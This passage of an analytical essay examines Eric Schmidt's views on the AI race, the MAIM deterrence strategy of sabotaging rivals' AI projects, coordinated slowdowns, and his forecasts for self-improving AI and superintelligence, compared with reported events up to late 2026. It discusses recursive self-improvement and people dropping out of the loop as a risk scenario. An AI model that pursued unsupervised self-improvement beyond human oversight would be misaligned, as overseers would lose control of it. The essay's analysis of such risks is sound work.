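MAIM amounts to letting a foreign government shut down the AI. That deals with the rival who carries on, and it also settles who has the authority, in the sense that any state able to sabotage the project can act. But it fits badly with the first order Schmidt would have given as emperor. If a Western win means a monopoly on superintelligence, MAIM predicts that China will sabotage it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which Schmidt and his two co-authors wrote for *Time*, describes the opposite case, with Beijing in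 the lead and close to self-improving AI, and considers how the United States might respond. MAIM is consistent with his wish to win only if winning means staying somewhat ahead without ever gaining a decisive lead.

The strongest criticism again concerns the threshold for attacking. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, and Mazarr later restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that no obvious line marks the moment to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

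Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied without Schmidt in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They pointed out that the strategy does name a line, an intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They also denied that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Talks, inspections and smaller acts of sabotage could make the line clearer over time. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that the danger of war comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

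Their definition is better than any Schmidt has given in an interview, because it separates AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. The power grid is a weaker example because everyone would know if the grid went down, and only the response is uncertain. A rival may not know whether an intelligence recursion has happened. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) made this the main objection to MAIM. Inspections would help a great deal, but two countries that let each other inspect their data centres would already have much of the trust that MAIM is supposed to do without.

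### Slowing down together

In 2026 Anthropic suggested a more cooperative approach, "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. All the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic believes a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less because its competitors would move ahead. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and told *Scientific American* that he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

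Amodei did then slow down somewhat. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei asked Congress for rules.

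Anthropic may gain from the delay even if nobody follows, since six more weeks of work on security and alignment could make its own model safer. But its competitors can keep training in the meantime, and an owner who unplugged a dangerous system alone would face the same problem. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to start with regulation inside the United States, before any international agreement. Such rules could hold the leading American companies to one pace but would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes, in an essay quoted by StanislavKrym, that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America alone slowed down for long, it could therefore lose the race that Schmidt wants it to win.

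## His dates for self-improving AI and superintelligence, compared with events

How soon anyone will have to choose between winning the race and unplugging a system depends on when AI can improve itself. Schmidt's own estimate for self-improving AI is around December 2029, and he expects superintelligence before the middle of 2035. Most of the earlier dates he gives come from the San Francisco consensus, which he reports without fully endorsing. The table converts his main forecasts into calendar dates.

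| When and where | Forecast | Whose view | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, *Noema* | A new world "within five years, not 10" | His own | May 2029 |
| December 2024, ABC | AI scientists "maybe in the next year or two" | His own | December 2025 to December 2026 |
| April 2025, SCSP summit | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers within a year | The industry's, including his | April 2026 |
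| April 2025, SCSP summit | AI matches the best graduate students in mathematics within a year | The industry's, including his | April 2026 |
| April 2025, SCSP summit | AGI in three to five years | San Francisco's, perhaps also his | April 2028 to April 2030 |
| April 2025, SCSP summit | Superintelligence within six years, "just based on scaling" | San Francisco's | April 2031 |
| July 2025, Paris | Superintelligence "within a decade" | His own | July 2035 |
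| July 2025, LinkedIn | Specialised AI "savants" in every field within five years | His own | July 2030 |
| 1 December 2025, Harvard | AI mathematicians within a year | "Many people" | December 2026 |
| 1 December 2025, Harvard | Self-improvement in two years | San Francisco's | December 2027 |
| 1 December 2025, Harvard | Self-improvement in four years | His own | December 2029 |
| December 2025, essay | Superintelligence in two to five years | Many AI experts | December 2027 to December 2030 |
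| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Superintelligence in two to three years | San Francisco's | March 2028 to March 2029 |

The April 2025 forecasts are the hardest to attribute. Schmidt introduced the ones about programmers and mathematicians with "We believe, as an industry", which includes him. He then said AGI would arrive in three to five years, and only afterwards said he called this the San Francisco consensus. Futurism attributed the AGI date to Schmidt himself and the superintelligence date to the San Francisco consensus. He defined AGI as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker or politician, so an AI that could only do an ordinary professional's job would not have qualified.

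By December he was distinguishing his own estimate from San Francisco's. "If you ask the San Francisco people, they'll say two years," he told the Harvard forum, and "If you ask me, I double that to four years," according to The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025). He may have made the same distinction in Paris that July. The organiser's page, RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, says the consensus is that AI will transform the world in about three years, while Schmidt's own view is about six. But Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes him giving six years as the top of San Francisco's range, so the organiser may have misunderstood him.

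Doubling other people's estimate is a crude correction. It doesn't explain why self-improvement would take four years rather than three or eight, and it makes Schmidt's date depend on theirs. If people in San Francisco cut their estimate to one year, doubling it would give two years.

In *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay dated 11 December, Schmidt wrote that most of the people leading AI development believe in scaling, expect superintelligence soon and are confident that AI will bring unprecedented benefits. He has some reservations because a consensus can be wrong, and he recalled that many people in Silicon Valley, himself included, were too optimistic in the 2000s about the internet's effect on society. He also noted that some leading researchers do not think today's language models can lead to AGI.

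Schmidt owns about 1% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company reaches its target valuation when it goes public, according to *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026). That is a reason to be careful with his enthusiasm for AI in general, but it doesn't explain why his dates are later than those predicted in San Francisco.

### How the dates moved

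The date by which people in San Francisco expect superintelligence, as Schmidt reports it, moved about two years earlier in eleven months. In April 2025 he said they expected it within six years, or by April 2031. In March 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he said they expected it within two to three years, or by March 2029.

Schmidt's own date for superintelligence has not visibly changed since Paris. At the Abundance Summit, Diamandis said Schmidt expected it sometime in the next decade, and Schmidt did not correct him.

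Schmidt may have pushed back his date for AI that develops AI. On ABC he expected AI scientists, which he had earlier described on PBS as computers developing AI, by December 2026 at the latest. A year later he put recursive self-improvement at December 2029. If the two are the same, he moved the date back three years. But he may have meant different degrees of independence, since an AI scientist can take instructions from people, while his Harvard definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system that learns without them.

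The *Noema* forecast is too vague to compare with the others, because almost any large change could count as a new world. The savants need not be superintelligent. A set of systems that each excelled in one field could fulfil that forecast even if none could improve itself.

### The argument from scaling

Schmidt's account of the consensus starts with scaling. The Harvard Crimson reported that he told the Harvard forum that more data, electricity and chips produce "this emergent behavior, one after the other". The first ability was language, as models learned to understand and write text. Agents add memory and a goal, and he summed them up in Paris as "language in, memory in, language out". Reasoning lets a model work through a problem in steps and go back when a step fails. A system with all three abilities can run an experiment from start to finish, and if the experiment is about AI, the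 system helps build its successor.

On ABC, Schmidt had described a million AI scientists replacing a thousand human ones. At the Abundance Summit, he gave San Francisco's version of the argument, in which a company switches on an AI research agent, runs as many copies as its electricity allows, and reaches "essentially a superintelligence moment". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* made a similar but smaller forecast, that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

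The first weak point is the step from scaling to particular abilities. Measured scaling laws are narrower than Schmidt's version. They relate the computation used in training, C, to a model's error in predicting text, L, roughly as L = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the error by 11%. The formula doesn't show when a model will be able to plan research, which developers find out by testing it. A date for superintelligence "just based on scaling" therefore depends on a guess about which abilities a lower error will bring.

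Scaling also needs electricity. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, quoted Schmidt as saying that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips". Schmidt estimated that the United States would be 92 gigawatts short by 2030, the output of about 60 nuclear plants, and that each gigawatt of data centres costs around $50 billion. He thought America could raise $5 trillion over five years to build 100 gigawatts. He has started a data-centre company, so he stands to gain if others agree with him. In March 2026 he acknowledged that scaling must stop working at some point, though he had seen no sign of it yet.

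The million agents would run into a shortage of chips even sooner. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a day, one for each of its 1,000 researchers. If a million agents share the same machines equally, each gets one experiment every 1,000 days, and the agents' own thinking also uses some of the chips. They could still speed up research a great deal by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them with less computing power. But the gain would be far smaller than the thousandfold increase in staff, and some training runs would still take months.

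Choosing what to investigate is a different problem from writing code. At the summit, Schmidt described a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and a test for success, starts the AI at seven in the evening and goes to bed. The AI finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt said the same work would once have taken him six months and ten Google programmers. This works because the programmer has already decided what to build and how to test it. A new research direction has no such test, and researchers may need months to learn that they chose badly. Schmidt, who had spent the previous week reviewing work on self-improvement, said scientists did not agree on how to do it. He said laboratory tests worked only in limited cases and called them "kind of demos".

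### Forecasts that have fallen due

In April 2025, when the United States alone had well over a million software developers, Schmidt predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. That had not happened by April 2026. In March he himself described a much milder effect, saying that AI was affecting jobs in software and some customer service but "not across the board". He said programmers were becoming directors of programming systems, and he expected the best of them to become more valuable. In October, Fore reported, he guessed that a company of 10,000 people had a couple of thousand it didn't need, mainly staff who coordinate other people's work.

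He was much closer about programming itself. In April 2025 he estimated that AI wrote 10 to 20% of the code in leading companies' research programmes. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives Anthropic's figures for its programming tool, Claude Code, whose success rate rose between September 2025 and May 2026 from under 40% to over 80% on substantial tasks, and from under 20% to 76% on open-ended problems.

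Producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. People then have to review that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the total gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and becomes eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56% of a week, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, and any further gain would require AI to take over the rest of the job.

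The mathematics forecasts were the most accurate. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It was the most famous of several open problems that AI helped to solve that year. The proof came within the year that "many people" had given at the Harvard forum. It came too late to test the April 2026 deadline directly, but the weaker claim, that AI would match the best graduate students by then, was probably also right. Schmidt had already said in July 2025 that a Google model performed at the 90th percentile of mathematics graduate students.

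Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Schmidt pointed out in Paris that a system can generate endless practice problems without human data, and a computer can often check a proof. People had also chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long ago, so solving it required extraordinary ability but not the judgment about what to work on that an independent researcher needs.

That distinction matters more for the AI scientists Schmidt promised on ABC within two years, by 15 December 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that this meant Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work. Schmidt's forecast came true in time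 if an AI scientist only has to carry out research, but has so far failed if it must also set its own research programme, as a senior scientist does. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that people still selected the research goals.

None of Schmidt's other forecasts is due yet. The two-year San Francisco forecast for self-improving AI runs until December 2027, and the earliest dates for superintelligence fall between then and March 2028.

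### Whether self-improvement has begun

In March 2026 Schmidt said of recursive self-improvement, "It's not happening yet." In June Anthropic said of the fully autonomous kind, "We are not there yet." Altman said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," Axios reported. The disagreement is partly over definitions, since some companies count any contribution by AI to better models, while others count only full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of self-improvement had been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next.

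The best evidence on the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

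The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Schmidt's own figures also suggest that development has become faster. At Stanford he said a model took about 18 months to prepare, train and fine-tune. In October 2026 he said it took about six months to build and two to test, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his interview with Norges Bank's investment arm. His two estimates may cover slightly different steps.

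Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's central estimate supports Cotra's argument, but the 1.4 figure does not.

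Suppose AI research advances in equal steps, each of which doubles the speed of research, and the first step takes a year. The second would take six months and the third three, and the infinite series would fit into two years because 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months. But if each step is also twice as hard as the last, the two effects cancel out and every step takes a year. METR has measured roughly one doubling, which is too little to tell which pattern AI research will follow.

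Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how far and how fast AI self-improvement will go. Patel (2026) published their conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI could keep finding ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data so much better that ten years of progress would fit into six months. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research fully, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027. He thinks remaining weaknesses, such as how much data models need, would then disappear quickly. Neither estimate settles whether self-improvement has already begun.

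Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, offers a stricter test than the share of code written by AI. By this test, self-improvement has begun in earnest when people are increasingly out of the loop, each advance speeds up the next, and the acceleration is likely to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. Anthropic may have met the second condition, but it has not clearly met the first, because people still supervise the work and choose its goals. Schmidt set an even stricter test in March, when he said that real self-improvement would mean telling a system to start, learn everything, discover things and report what it had learned. He said this "doesn't work yet".

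Schmidt's four-year estimate now looks cautious beside the forecasts of many people in the field. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Two months earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, had warned that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies alarm, and that the main risks people there debated in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived on schedule. These are good reasons to discount dates from San Francisco, as Schmidt does. But people there were much closer than their critics on mathematics and code, and if Schmidt had always doubled their estimates, his dates for both would have been too late.
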